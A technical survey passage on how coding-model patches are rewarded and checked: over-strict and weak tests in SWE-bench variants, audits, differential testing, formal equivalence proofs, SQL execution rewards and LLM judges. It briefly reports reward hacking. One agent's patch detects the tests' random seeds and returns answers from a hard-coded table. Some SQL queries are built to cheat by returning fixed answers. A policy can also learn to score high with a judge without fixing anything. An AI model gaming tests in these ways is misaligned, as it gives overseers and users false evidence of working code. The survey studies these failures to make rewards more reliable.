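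A patch that adds a check to the existing `average` function produces the same page for every course as the developer's solution. But it contains no function called `mean_or_zero`, so the test fails at the import line and the patch earns 0. A model couldn't have learned that name from the bug report, because the user reported only that the page crashed.

Partial credit wouldn't help much here. When an import in a test file fails, Python can't run any of the file's tests, so the patch also loses credit for old tests unrelated to the fix.

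The developer could have written a test that accepted more solutions. A test that opened the page for an empty course and expected a 0 would accept the model's patch but still reject a page that read "no scores yet". A test that checked only that the page opened would accept both, but it would also accept a page showing a wrong number.

The same problem occurs in SWE-bench Verified. In one example from pylint, a Python code checker, the task is to make a diagram-drawing tool show type hints (notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds). The developer's solution added a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention, and the tests import it by name. Many valid solutions therefore fail with an import error, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

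Error messages cause a similar problem. A user of astropy, an astronomy library, reported that removing a required column from a table of measurements produced a confusing message, which could say that the program expected "time" but found "time". The developer's new message lists all the required columns, and the test requires that exact wording. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) use this case in *SWE-ABS* to show how a test can depend on one phrasing of a message. A patch whose message named only the missing column would also have cleared up the confusion, but it would have failed the test.

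SWE-bench requires that a test fail before the developer's fix and pass after it, but this doesn't exclude tests that reject other correct solutions. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, a review of how researchers check patches. The change from fail to pass shows that a test can distinguish the buggy program from the developer's repaired version, but not whether it will accept a third version, which may be correct but lack the developer's function or message.

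### What OpenAI's audits counted

When OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in 2024, it described the original benchmark's tests as often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the issue. It had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks to remove such cases.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks. It had picked tasks that its o3 model failed to solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked any problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 82 tasks, or 59.4%:

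| Finding | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on implementation details | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check functions that the task statement doesn't mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 7 | 5.1% |
| No serious flaw found | 56 | 40.6% |

OpenAI's summary attributes the whole 59.4% to tests that reject correct solutions, but the body of the article more carefully attributes it to "test design and/or problem description". Only the 49 tasks in the top row clearly have tests that are too strict about how a model writes its solution.

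The 26 tasks in the next row have a different problem. In one from sympy, a mathematics library, the developer's pull request fixed three faults in the function `nthroot_mod`. The tests check all three, but the task statement describes only one, so models often fix that one and fail. Describing the other two faults in the statement would make this task fair without changing the tests.

The 59.4% figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and unfair tests are one reason for failing. If the other 362 tasks had no flaws, the 82 flawed tasks would make up 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified, and the 49 with over-strict tests would make up 9.8%. The real shares are probably higher, since a model can pass an over-strict test by guessing the right name or remembering it.

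Some models evidently remember developers' solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from Django, require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task statement doesn't explicitly specify. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. In training, a test like this would reward the model for remembering the developer's solution, much as a text match does.

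OpenAI initially recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, but withdrew the advice after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers all 731 public tasks, of which an automated filter flagged 286. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the whole benchmark). Engineers, five to a task, reviewed the same 286 and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. These figures leave out any flaws that the filter missed.

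A "broken" task can fail a correct solution, because its tests are too strict or its statement is incomplete or misleading, or it can pass an incomplete solution, because its tests check too little. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%. If all of those tasks are among the broken ones, the main risk in the remaining broken tasks, 23% to 25% of the benchmark, is that a correct solution fails.

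Some correct solutions to those tasks can still pass. OpenAI reports that the best models pass 80.3% of the benchmark, so even by the agents' lower count of broken tasks, the models must pass some of them. Both audits counted flawed tasks but didn't measure what share of correct patches the tests reject.

### Wrong patches that pass

Developers' tests also accept code that doesn't work. One issue in seaborn, a plotting library, is a request to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data in its two lists of values, *x* and *y*. The developer's test has gaps in both lists. An agent built by IBM wrote a patch that removes the gaps from each list separately and reports an error if the two lists then differ in length. The patch passes the test but fails for a user whose data has a gap in *x* alone.

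*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found this patch by having GPT-4o write additional tests for SWE-bench, then running them on the developer's patch and on agents' patches that had passed the original tests. Where the results differed, two of the researchers read the code to decide whether the original tests were at fault.

SWE-ABS, a later project with the same lead author, searches for gaps more aggressively. It finds lines of code related to the fix that the tests never run, and has a model write tests for them. It then asks a model for deliberately wrong patches that still pass the tests, and adds tests to catch them.

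| Study and benchmark | Passing patches checked | Rejected by new tests |
|---|---|---|
| UTBoost, 23 tasks from SWE-bench Lite | 599 | 170 (28.4%) |
| UTBoost, 26 tasks from SWE-bench Verified | 584 | 92 (15.7%) |
| SWE-ABS, all of SWE-bench Verified | 11,041 | 2,184 (19.8%) |

The UTBoost percentages cover only tasks where the team had already found weak tests, while the SWE-ABS figure covers all 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents. When Yu and colleagues ran the UTBoost tests on those patches, the tests rejected only 105, or about 1%. The estimated number of wrong patches therefore depends heavily on how thoroughly researchers test the patches.

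Some of the wrong patches that UTBoost found had been marked correct because of a bug in SWE-bench's log reader, not because the tests were weak. SWE-bench reads the log of each test run to find out which tests passed, and its program misread entries that ran over two lines. Fixing the program exposed 64 wrong patches in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of tasks, and 79 in SWE-bench Verified, nearly as many as UTBoost's new tests exposed there. Allowing for overlap, the new tests and the repaired program exposed 345 wrong patches in the two benchmarks.

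Wu and colleagues describe a stranger version of this problem in an evaluation from earlier research on automatic repair. The program being repaired was the interpreter for PHP, a programming language, and the patched interpreter helped judge its own tests.

SWE-ABS lowers the leading agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2%. It also implies that one in five accepted patches is wrong, well above the 6.9% that Rajan's reviewers found among SWE-smith patches. The two figures come from different tasks and agents, and they also use different standards, because SWE-ABS counts a patch as wrong if it fails any of the new tests.

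One of its main examples shows how debatable that can be. The task, from a Django issue, is to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The developer's code converts the password to text first, and 25 agents' patches don't. A new test supplies a number as the password, and all 25 fail. The missing conversion would cause an error with such a password. But whether Django has to accept a number there is a question about its requirements, which the issue doesn't settle.

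Two of the researchers read 100 rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. This is evidence that many rejections are justified. But they aimed to sort errors by type, so their counts aren't an independent estimate of how many rejected patches were correct.

### New tests must pass on the developer's code

UTBoost and SWE-ABS both use the developer's patch to check their new tests. Models often write tests with wrong expected results, so if the accepted patch fails a new test, the most likely explanation is that the test is wrong. But this check also assumes that the developer's code is correct on every input in the tests.

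In the version of the course example where the developer's commit also rounded averages to two decimal places, the developer's code returns 1.33 for scores of 1, 1 and 2, while a patch that fixes only the crash returns 1.3333. If a model writes a new test that expects 1.3333, the developer's code fails it. Under the SWE-ABS instructions, the model has to adjust the inputs or expected outputs until the tests pass, so it may change the expected value to 1.33. The developer's code then passes the test, but the patch that did only what the user asked fails it.

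The rule can likewise keep the tests from catching the developer's mistakes. If the reference solution gives a wrong answer for some input, it fails a test that expects the right answer, and the researchers drop or change that test, while a test that expects the wrong answer passes.

Yu and colleagues had the model that wrote the tests check them for exact error messages, unnecessary requirements about order, and other ties to the developer's code, and loosen those requirements. They also had three models judge whether altered versions of the reference solution were equivalent to it. If the tests rejected a version that most of the three considered equivalent, another step relaxed the tests.

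Despite these precautions, the team inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 whose new tests depended on the developer's particular solution. They call this a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but 10.6% is the share of tasks with such tests. The share of correct patches that the tests reject could be higher or lower.

The team then corrected the tests for the 53 tasks, and the 2,184 rejected patches include those that the corrected tests rejected. Without these tasks, the total falls to 1,683, or 15.2% of all the patches. Nearly a quarter of the rejections therefore come from tasks where the automated method went wrong and people had to repair the tests.

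Manual inspection is harder for the tens of thousands of tasks in a training set. PatchDiff compares patches by running them, but people still have to examine the differences it finds. Wu and colleagues note that it has a separate label for uncertain cases.

### The case for tests as the main reward

In their survey, Masud and colleagues prefer tests to other rewards for issue fixing. They consider tests the most faithful check available because the results reflect what a patch does and don't depend on another model's opinion. If a trainer adds other signals, such as similarity, they warn against combining them with test results in a simple weighted sum, because a high similarity score could then make up for a failed test. They suggest using such signals only among patches that pass, or to choose which patches to test.

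The evidence suggests that tests reject fewer correct solutions than text matching would. Requiring a match with the developer's text would have rejected nearly all the passing patches that Rajan compared, on tasks of every kind. Over-strict tests affect a minority of tasks, and even there they accept any solution that meets the extra requirement.

In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) add 3.0 to the reward for passing the developer's tests, while all the other terms together vary by at most 2.6. A patch that fails those tests therefore always ranks below one that passes, even if the tests are wrong to reject it. The agent also writes tests for its own patch, and the reward falls by 0.5 if they accept a patch that the developer's tests reject. On the pylint task, an agent that fixed the problem without a function called `get_annotation`, and wrote a fair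 test for its fix, would miss the 3.0 and also lose 0.5. Mohsin and colleagues say that their results measure agreement with the benchmark's tests, not correctness in a wider sense.

When project maintainers decide whether to merge a patch, they too use a wider standard, which a test reward can't take into account. Masud and colleagues point out that a program can behave correctly and still be insecure, slow or hard to understand. A maintainer might refuse such a patch even if it passes every test, or accept one that fails only because its new function has a different name from the one the tests expect. OpenAI adds that pull requests often grow out of long discussions between maintainers and contributors, so the task statement and the tests may not record everything they agreed on.

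Running tests also takes a lot of computing power. Each step of DeepSWE's final training run started 512 containers, which are isolated copies of a project with everything it needs to run. Parallel experiments brought the total to thousands of containers at once, enough to crash the software that managed them. Together AI had to spread the work over a cluster that could grow beyond 1,000 processor cores, in addition to the 64 graphics processors that trained the model for six days.

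The supply of runnable tasks is also limited. Song and colleagues drew on four public collections totaling about 27,700 tasks, half of them from SWE-smith, whereas SWE-RL's text comparison could use millions of pull requests.

Many runnable tasks also teach the model nothing, because every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. Together AI found that its model often failed every attempt at tasks from SWE-smith and another collection, SWE-Gym. Song and colleagues removed tasks whose attempts all had the same result before training, which should also remove some tasks with impossible tests. But a task stays in if one attempt guesses the name that the tests require, and the training update then discourages correct patches that used another name.

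Finally, test results aren't always repeatable. Some tests fail because of the operating system, the Python version or a slow machine, and containers sometimes fail to start. Song and colleagues exclude attempts affected by container failures from the update, but a test failure that happens by chance looks the same as one caused by a bug.

Requiring every test to pass makes it more likely that a correct solution will be rejected. If each of 100 tests has an independent 0.1% chance of failing for an unrelated reason, a correct patch passes them all with a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, so nearly one correct attempt in ten would receive no reward. Running a sample of 20 tests would raise the probability to 98%, but the sample might omit a test that would catch a real fault.

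## Can equivalence be checked by running or proving?

A test records the expected result for a few inputs, but running the developer's solution can supply one for any input. The solution then serves as a source of expected behaviour, and how its code is written no longer matters. However, two programs can agree on every tested input and still differ on an untested one.

### No program can always decide

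Schesch and Ernst consider equivalent behaviour the best standard for comparing code, but they rule it out as infeasible. One of their reasons is that equivalence is undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly determine for every pair of programs whether they behave the same. This follows from Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no program can always decide from another program's code whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem applies here because only some programs behave like the developer's solution.

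A small example shows why:

```
def reference(x):
    return 0

def candidate(x):
    mystery()
    return 0
```

Here `mystery` stands for any calculation. If it finishes, both functions return 0 for every `x` and are equivalent. If it runs forever, the candidate never returns, so the functions are not equivalent. A perfect equivalence checker could therefore determine whether any calculation finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that for every calculation.

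The theorem rules out only a checker that is right about every pair. A checker can still settle many pairs if it may return "unknown" for the rest. The theorem also doesn't apply when there are finitely many possible inputs and every program is sure to finish. Two functions that each take two 32-bit numbers have 2⁶⁴ possible inputs. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years, but software that reasons about the functions as formulas can sometimes prove them equal in seconds.

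### Running both versions on new inputs

Differential testing is the simplest approach. A program generates inputs, runs the reference solution and the candidate on each one, and compares the results. Any difference disproves equivalence, but matching results don't prove it, because the two could still differ on untested inputs.

In a large project, the hard part is finding inputs that reach the changed code. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, built a tool called PatchDiff for this. It first runs the project's own tests and records the chain of function calls from each test to the changed code. The first function outside the test files in each chain becomes a target, because developers call it directly in tests and so usually have expectations about its behavior. PatchDiff keeps up to ten targets, prioritizing those with short chains.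 For each target, it gives GPT-4o mini both patches and the relevant code, and asks for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. It then runs each test 20 times on both versions and keeps the test only if one version passes every run and the other fails at least one.

The team applied PatchDiff to 877 patches from three coding agents, all of which SWE-bench Verified had accepted, and found a difference from the developer's patch in 260 (29.6%). They also ran each project's full set of tests, because SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developer's pull request changed. After running the relevant tests another 20 times on the developer's patch to filter out unstable results, they found that 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) had broken something. Of the 260 patches that PatchDiff flagged, 215 had passed all the developers' tests.

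Wu and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They found 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51. If the sample is representative, about 11% of all accepted patches were wrong, though they caution that this estimate depends on how the sample was drawn. A reward that gave 0 for any difference would have penalised all 77 patches, although they found only 22 wrong.

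Still, half of those 22 had passed every test the developers wrote, so new inputs do expose errors that existing tests miss. In the SWE-smith data, Rajan found an agent's patch that checked for the random seeds used in the tests and returned answers from a hard-coded table. Fresh inputs reveal such a patch even though it passes the fixed tests. Rajan's comparisons cost about five cents per patch in model fees, which is little for an audit but adds up over the hundreds of thousands of attempts in a training run.

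### Which differences should cost reward

One of the patches that PatchDiff flagged concerns how sympy writes a tuple, a fixed sequence of values, as Python code. A tuple with one element needs a comma, as in `(1,)`, because Python reads `(1)` as the plain number 1. Sympy left the comma out. The developer's fix puts a comma before every tuple's closing bracket, while an agent's patch adds one only for tuples with a single element:

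| Elements in the tuple | Before the fix | Developer's fix | Agent's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | `(1)` | `(1,)` | `(1,)` |
| Two | `(1, 2)` | `(1, 2,)` | `(1, 2)` |
| None | `()` | `(,)` | `()` |

Both patches repair the reported bug. For a two-element tuple, their outputs differ as text, but Python parses both as the same tuple, so whether the patches count as equivalent depends on whether the checker compares the text or the parsed values. For the empty tuple, which the bug report didn't cover, the developer's fix produces `(,)`, which isn't valid Python. A reward for matching the developer's output would penalise the agent for handling this case correctly.

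Ignoring every input that the issue doesn't mention would also be a mistake. In another sympy task, creating a point with automatic evaluation off failed with a false error about imaginary coordinates. An agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off, which removed the false errors but also allowed points whose coordinates really were imaginary. The patch should lose reward for allowing those points, because that wasn't part of the requested fix.

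Comparing both patches with the unfixed code helps to tell the two cases apart. Of the two original results, the developer changed only the one for the empty tuple, and the agent changed only the one for imaginary coordinates. One possible rule is therefore to penalise a patch that contradicts the issue, or that changes behaviour which the developer's fix preserves and the issue doesn't require changing.

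That rule doesn't help when there is no old behaviour to compare. In matplotlib, a plotting library, a user couldn't save a figure with pickle, Python's tool for storing objects. With the developer's fix, a reloaded figure still gives access to its canvas, the surface it is drawn on, but with one agent's patch the canvas is missing. The issue doesn't specify which should happen, and the old program crashed before reaching that point. The agent's patch was one of the 51 that the reviewers couldn't judge.

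### Comparing syntax trees without the names

Some differences can be removed without running the code. A normalised match, as in LLMergeJ's training, deletes comments and evens out spacing. A program can also parse the code into a syntax tree and replace the names the programmer chose.

Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs*, do this to train models on garbled instructions for which they have no correct answers. The model writes 64 programs for each task. Another program parses each one, replaces the names of variables, functions and arguments with placeholders, writes out the tree as text and computes a short fingerprint of that text. Programs with the same fingerprint form a group. Take these two functions:

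```
def average(scores):
    total = sum(scores)
    return total / len(scores)

def mean(values):
    s = sum(values)
    return s / len(values)
```

With placeholders, both become:

```
def f0(v0):
    v1 = sum(v0)
    return v1 / len(v0)
```

The replacement has to be consistent, with a different placeholder for each name. If every variable got the same placeholder, `a - b` would match `a - a`.

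Unlike LLMergeJ's text rules, this comparison accepts a renamed variable and detects an extra space inside a printed message, because the message is part of the tree. It still treats `a + b` and `b + a` as different, as it does an `if` statement and the same statement with its condition negated and its branches swapped.

In a repository, replacing every name would also be unsafe. If other files call `average`, a patch that renames it to `mean` breaks them, yet the fingerprints still match. A patch checker would have to replace only names used solely inside a function.

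The team uses the fingerprints only to choose a target. The first program in the largest group takes the place of a reference solution, and the reward for new attempts depends mostly on how closely their text matches it. An attempt with the same structure as the target but different names therefore earns less than an exact copy. Giving full credit for a matching fingerprint would remove that penalty.

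### Circuits compared by simulation

Some narrower languages allow a much more thorough comparison, such as Verilog, which is used to describe digital circuits. Every Verilog circuit declares its inputs and outputs and how many bits each has, so a program can generate valid inputs without help from a model.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *QiMeng-CodeV-R1*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model by testing its Verilog designs against reference designs from GitHub. For each reference, a program identifies the inputs, outputs, clock and reset signal. It then feeds the same random inputs to the reference and the candidate, in 100 sequences of 1,000 steps, and compares the outputs after every step. Circuits with a clock normally go through a second round with random resets. The reward is 1 if the format is correct and no output ever differs, and 0 otherwise. Under that rule, a simulation that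 never finishes would also earn 0.

Simulation can show that two circuits match only on the inputs tried. When a model inserted subtle errors into clocked circuits, the simulation caught 65% of the errors, while model-written tests caught 40%. When a design was compared with itself, the simulation wrongly rejected it in 0.3% of cases, and the model-written tests did so in 7.6%. Comparing a design with itself is an easy check, because it doesn't measure how often the simulation rejects a correct design that differs from the reference on inputs where the output doesn't matter.

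Zhu and colleagues reduced that risk when they chose the training tasks. One model described each GitHub design, and another tried to rebuild the design from the description alone. The researchers kept a task only if the rebuilt circuit behaved like the original. If a description leaves some behaviour open, the rebuilt circuit will probably differ, and the filter will remove the task. The filter also removes tasks that are clear but too hard for the rebuilding model. After another filter for difficulty, about 3,100 tasks remained.

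Reinforcement learning on these tasks raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 57.4% to 72.9% on RTLLM, a set of circuit design problems, and from 65.2% to 68.8% on VerilogEval v2 when the model worked from a written specification. The model had already learned from a stronger model's solutions, so these gains come from the reinforcement learning stage. They don't show how well a text-based reward would have worked on the same tasks.

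A circuit with several outputs also allows partial credit based on behaviour. *QiMeng-SALV* (2025) describes comparing each output with the reference separately, so the model can still learn from a design with two of three outputs correct.

### Compiler code checked by proof

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a machine. LLVM, which many compilers use, translates the source code into an intermediate language and then rewrites short stretches of that code to run faster. A rewrite must not change what the program does, so the original code is a complete specification for the rewrite.

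The tool Alive2 checks such rewrites by turning both versions into logical formulas and using a solver to search for an input on which they differ. If no such input exists, the rewrite is correct. Liao, Xu and colleagues explain in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) that the exact standard is refinement, which is slightly weaker than equivalence. The new code must return the same result as the original wherever that result is defined, but it may do anything where the result is undefined, as after a division by zero.

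Fang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-VeriOpt*, built this verdict into the reward for a 3-billion-parameter model. They also had a reference solution for each function, which was LLVM's own rewrite. The reward is

$$r = t\,(1 + a\,(1 + m)) + b$$

where *t* is 1 for the correct format, *a* is 1 if Alive2 proves the rewrite correct, *m* is 1 if the text is identical to LLVM's version, and *b* is a text similarity score from 0 to 1.

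| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Proved correct, identical to LLVM's version | 4 |
| Proved correct, different text | 2 to 3 |
| Correct format, no proof | 1 to 2 |
| Wrong format | 0 to 1 |

Similarity gives the model some guidance when it has no proof, but it can't give a wrong rewrite a higher reward than a proved one. This avoids the main fault of a pure similarity reward, although a copy of LLVM's version still gets a higher reward than an equally correct alternative. In the last stage of training, the team stopped using LLVM's version and rewarded only rewrites that were proved correct and estimated to run faster than the original.

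If Alive2 can't reach a verdict, *a* is 0, so the rewrite gets no more reward than a wrong one. This happened for only 1.5% of the final model's outputs, partly because the functions are short and the team had excluded training examples that Alive2 couldn't settle. When the model is in use, the original code stays unless Alive2 can prove the rewrite correct.

Before training, 73.2% of the model's outputs passed Alive2, but most of those were copies of the input, and only 16.4% of all outputs were both new and correct. After training, about 88% were. By the team's estimate, the resulting code ran 2.30 times as fast as unoptimised code, close to the 2.39 times of LLVM's own rewrites, and it beat LLVM's version on 20.1% of functions. A reward for matching LLVM's text would have discouraged the rewrites that beat LLVM's. Fine-tuning also contributed to the gains. After an initial round of reinforcement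 learning, the model's output was correct only 50.1% of the time, and the team then fine-tuned the model on its own errors together with Alive2's explanations.

Even a proof from Alive2 has limits, because the tool checks only a fixed number of passes through a loop. Fang and colleagues found a couple of cases where its verdict was wrong, probably for that reason. Alive2 can also run out of time on complicated arithmetic. Liao and colleagues address both problems by having a language model write proofs in Lean, a language whose small core program checks every step. Their system settled 147 of 148 rewrites, including ten correct ones on which Alive2 had timed out. They used the system to check code and did not train a model with it.

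### Database queries compared by their results

SQL is a language for asking questions of a database. Trainers usually run the model's query and the reference query on one database and give a reward of 1 if the results match. *Reward Blindness* (2026) lists Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 and SQL-R1 as systems trained this way. A query that never returns a result gets 0, though some trainers give a small reward to any query that runs, such as 0.1 in *Agentar-Scale-SQL* (2025). The method assumes, as *Reinforcing Code Generation* (2025) puts it, that "if the answer is correct, so is the code".

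*Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* (Rai, Singh and Aggarwal, 2026) shows that a wrong query can earn the full reward when it is tested on only one database. The paper's model was asked how many distinct customers had bought groceries in 2025, but its query counted orders. Each customer in the database had placed one order, so both counts were 10 and the query earned the full reward. In a copy of the database where some customers had ordered repeatedly, the query returned 15 when the right answer was 12.

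They therefore ran each query on hidden copies of the database as well, with rows added or changed to expose common errors. To measure the effect, they wrote thousands of queries that they knew to be right or wrong:

| Queries | Full reward with one database | Full reward with hidden copies |
|---|---|---|
| With a realistic bug | 29.5% | 16.8% |
| Built to cheat, for example by returning a fixed answer | 54.1% | 1.9% |
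| Correct | 100% | 100% |

The stricter check didn't produce a better model. Over three training runs with each reward, models trained with one database answered 11.7% of the test questions correctly, and those trained with hidden copies answered 8.4%, compared with 9.4% before reinforcement learning. The gap between the two rewards ranged from 7.2 points in favour of one database to 1.2 points in favour of hidden copies, so the experiment doesn't establish which is better. Rai and colleagues think the signal was too weak, because the two rewards disagreed on only 5% to 7% of attempts.

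When a reward already uses execution, adding similarity to the reference query may do harm. *Text-to-SPARQL Generation with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results for SPARQL, a related query language. With similarity and length terms added to the reward, the share of queries that ran rose from 83% to 85%, but accuracy on questions meant to test generalisation fell from 53% to 48%.

### What stands in the way in ordinary repositories

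Compiler rewrites suit an equivalence check because the old program is correct by definition. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle to whole functions. Their agents write a faster version of a function and a Lean proof that it returns the same result for every input, and they succeeded on 156 of 189 functions. With a bug fix, the old program is wrong, so the developer's fix has to serve as the specification, including every choice that the issue left open.

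Side effects are another obstacle. Many functions in a repository are used for their effects, such as writing a file or updating a database, and comparing return values misses these. Ye and colleagues left out input, output and calls to code in other languages, because Lean doesn't define how they behave. Results that depend on the time or random numbers can also differ between two runs of the same program.

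A proof also needs an exact description of every library function the code calls. Few real applications are written in Lean, so Ye and colleagues had agents translate 17 applications into Lean from C, C++, Go and Rust. They then proved that 92 rewritten functions matched the translations, but they could only test whether the translations matched the original programs.

Running the code avoids the need for a proof but requires a working installation of the project. The PatchDiff team also tried two existing test generators for Python, Pynguin and CoverUp. Both need Python 3.10 or later, which only 14.8% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks use. On the 133 patches that remained, Pynguin produced tests for 3 and CoverUp for 40, and none found a difference. CoverUp had trouble with requirements such as the database that Django needs. PatchDiff found differences in 56 of the 133, but it starts from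 the developers' own tests, so it needs everything a test-based reward needs, plus a model to write new inputs.

Merge conflicts come with even less of the setup needed to run the code. Merge-Bench gives the model a fragment of one file, which can't run by itself. To compare how two resolutions behave, a trainer would have to rebuild the whole project as it stood at that merge, with all its other conflicts resolved, and then find inputs that execute the conflicting lines.

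## Can a model judge whether a different patch is correct?

A language model can read a patch without installing the project it belongs to, and it may recognise that `return b+a` is equivalent to `return a+b`. The Nemotron-Cascade team used Kimi-Dev-72B to score how close a patch came in meaning to the developer's. Newer judges also search the rest of the project before they decide. The best of them agree with the developers' tests on about nine patches in ten, and in one experiment, training a policy on a judge's scores worked almost as well as training it on real test results. But most of these judges learned from test results, including incorrect ones, and a policy can learn to get high scores from a judge without fixing anything.

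### Predicting test results by reading

No program can always decide whether two patches behave alike, so in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) asked their judge a narrower question. It had to decide whether two patches are "equivalent modulo tests", meaning that every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test has the same result with both. The developer's patch passes all these tests, so another patch is equivalent to it if that patch would pass them all too.

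The judge is an agent that can search and read the project's files but can't run the project or look at its history. Ugare and Chandra at Meta added a template to the prompt that the judge must fill in before answering. It must state what each patch changes, then trace each relevant test through both versions of the code and say whether the test would pass. If it concludes that the patches differ, it must name a test that would give different results for them, and otherwise it must explain why no test would.

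A bug in Django shows what the template adds. Django mishandled two-digit years for dates before the year 1000, and two patches replaced the faulty line in different ways:

```
return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]
```

```
return '%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)
```

For the year 476, both lines seem to give 76. Without the template, the judge treated `format` as Python's built-in function and called the patches equivalent. With the template, it looked up `format` and found that the same file defines its own version, which expects a date and crashes when given a number. The patch that calls `format` therefore fails the tests, and the other passes.

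On 170 pairs of patches that Ugare and Chandra had picked to be difficult, the template raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 from 78.2% to 88.8%, but the judge took nearly three times as many steps. They then tried a more typical sample of 200 patches from an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro, half of which had passed the tests. Difflib, the text comparison behind SWE-RL's reward, classified 73% of these correctly when every patch that scored above 0.4 counted as correct. They chose 0.4 because it worked best on these same 200 patches, so a threshold set in advance would probably do worse. Models did better:

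| How the judge worked | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One call, with the issue and both patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| One call, with the changed files as well | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Agent exploring the project | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Agent exploring the project, with the template | 91.5% | 93.0% |

Exploring the project hardly helped Opus 4.5 until it also had a template specifying what to look for. In the 14 cases it still got wrong, it had usually assumed what a function did without tracing it, guessed the behaviour of an outside library from its function names, or noticed a real difference and dismissed it. Anthropic has since released stronger models, which would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

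The agent could also read the tests, which were in the copy of the project it explored, and the template included an instruction to trace them. Ugare and Chandra concede that this limits the method to tasks that come with tests, so it removes the need to run them but doesn't help with the many pull requests that have none. A judge that predicts test results accurately will also reproduce the tests' faults. In the pylint task whose tests import `get_annotation` by name, a patch without that function isn't equivalent modulo tests, however well it fixes the bug.

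### Dockerless: questions, evidence, verdict

In *Dockerless*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a judge for projects where nobody has set up the tests. It receives the issue, the reference solution, the candidate patch and the project's files.

The judge first reads the issue and the reference solution and writes two to four questions about where the fix belongs, what the code should do, what evidence would confirm a fix and what else might break. For the course page that crashed on an empty list, a useful question would be which other functions call `average`. A separate copy of the model investigates each question with commands that can search and print files but not change them, and returns a short answer that cites files and line numbers. The judge then reads the issue, both patches and all the answers, and outputs 1 if it decides the candidate resolves the issue or 0 if it doesn't.

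The reward comes from how strongly the model favours one verdict over the other. Before a model picks a token, it assigns each possible token a number called a logit, which is higher for likelier tokens. If the logits for the two verdicts are ℓ₁ and ℓ₀, the score is

$$r = \frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_0} + e^{\ell_1}}$$

Logits of 3 for "1" and 1 for "0" give a score of 0.88.

In the published prompts, the copies that search the project receive the issue and the reference solution but not the candidate, so a misleading patch can't influence the search. But the search can miss a problem that only the candidate introduces, such as a call to a function that works differently from what its name suggests.

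To train the judge, Zeng and colleagues had a stronger model, GLM-5, carry out the whole procedure on patches whose test results they already knew. They kept the runs whose verdict agreed with the tests, which covered about 3,700 issues, and fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on them.

A judge's AUC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct patch above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. Dockerless reached an AUC of 0.810 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.721 on a multilingual benchmark. GPT-5.4, which also saw the reference solution but had no special training, reached 0.759 and 0.595. Its AUC probably understates how well it judges patches, because it gave only yes-or-no verdicts, which can't rank two patches that both got a yes. The questions Dockerless asks account for about half of its lead over GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, since the same trained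 judge reached 0.783 without them.

One test case is a correct matplotlib patch that adds a condition to an existing line, whereas the developer's patch introduces a new variable. The test patch's text similarity to the developer's was 0.468, so the 0.5 cut-off that the Nemotron-Cascade team tried would have reduced its reward to 0. Dockerless found that the test patch covered both the horizontal and vertical axes, as the fix required, and scored it 0.996.

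### Training with the judge in place of tests

Zeng and colleagues first used Dockerless to choose examples for fine-tuning. From 16,000 attempts at other issues, they kept the 4,000 with the highest scores. The fine-tuned model resolved 60.6% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 58.2% for a model fine-tuned on 4,000 attempts picked at random. They then continued from the 60.6% model with reinforcement learning, using three different rewards:

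| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this stage) | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |
| DeepSWE verifier | 60.6% | 47.3% | 34.1% |
| Dockerless | 62.0% | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| Real tests | 62.4% | 51.3% | 35.7% |

Together AI and its partner built the DeepSWE verifier to judge attempts by their DeepSWE agent and choose among them. Training with it as the reward did not measurably improve the policy, while training with Dockerless gave results close to those from real tests.

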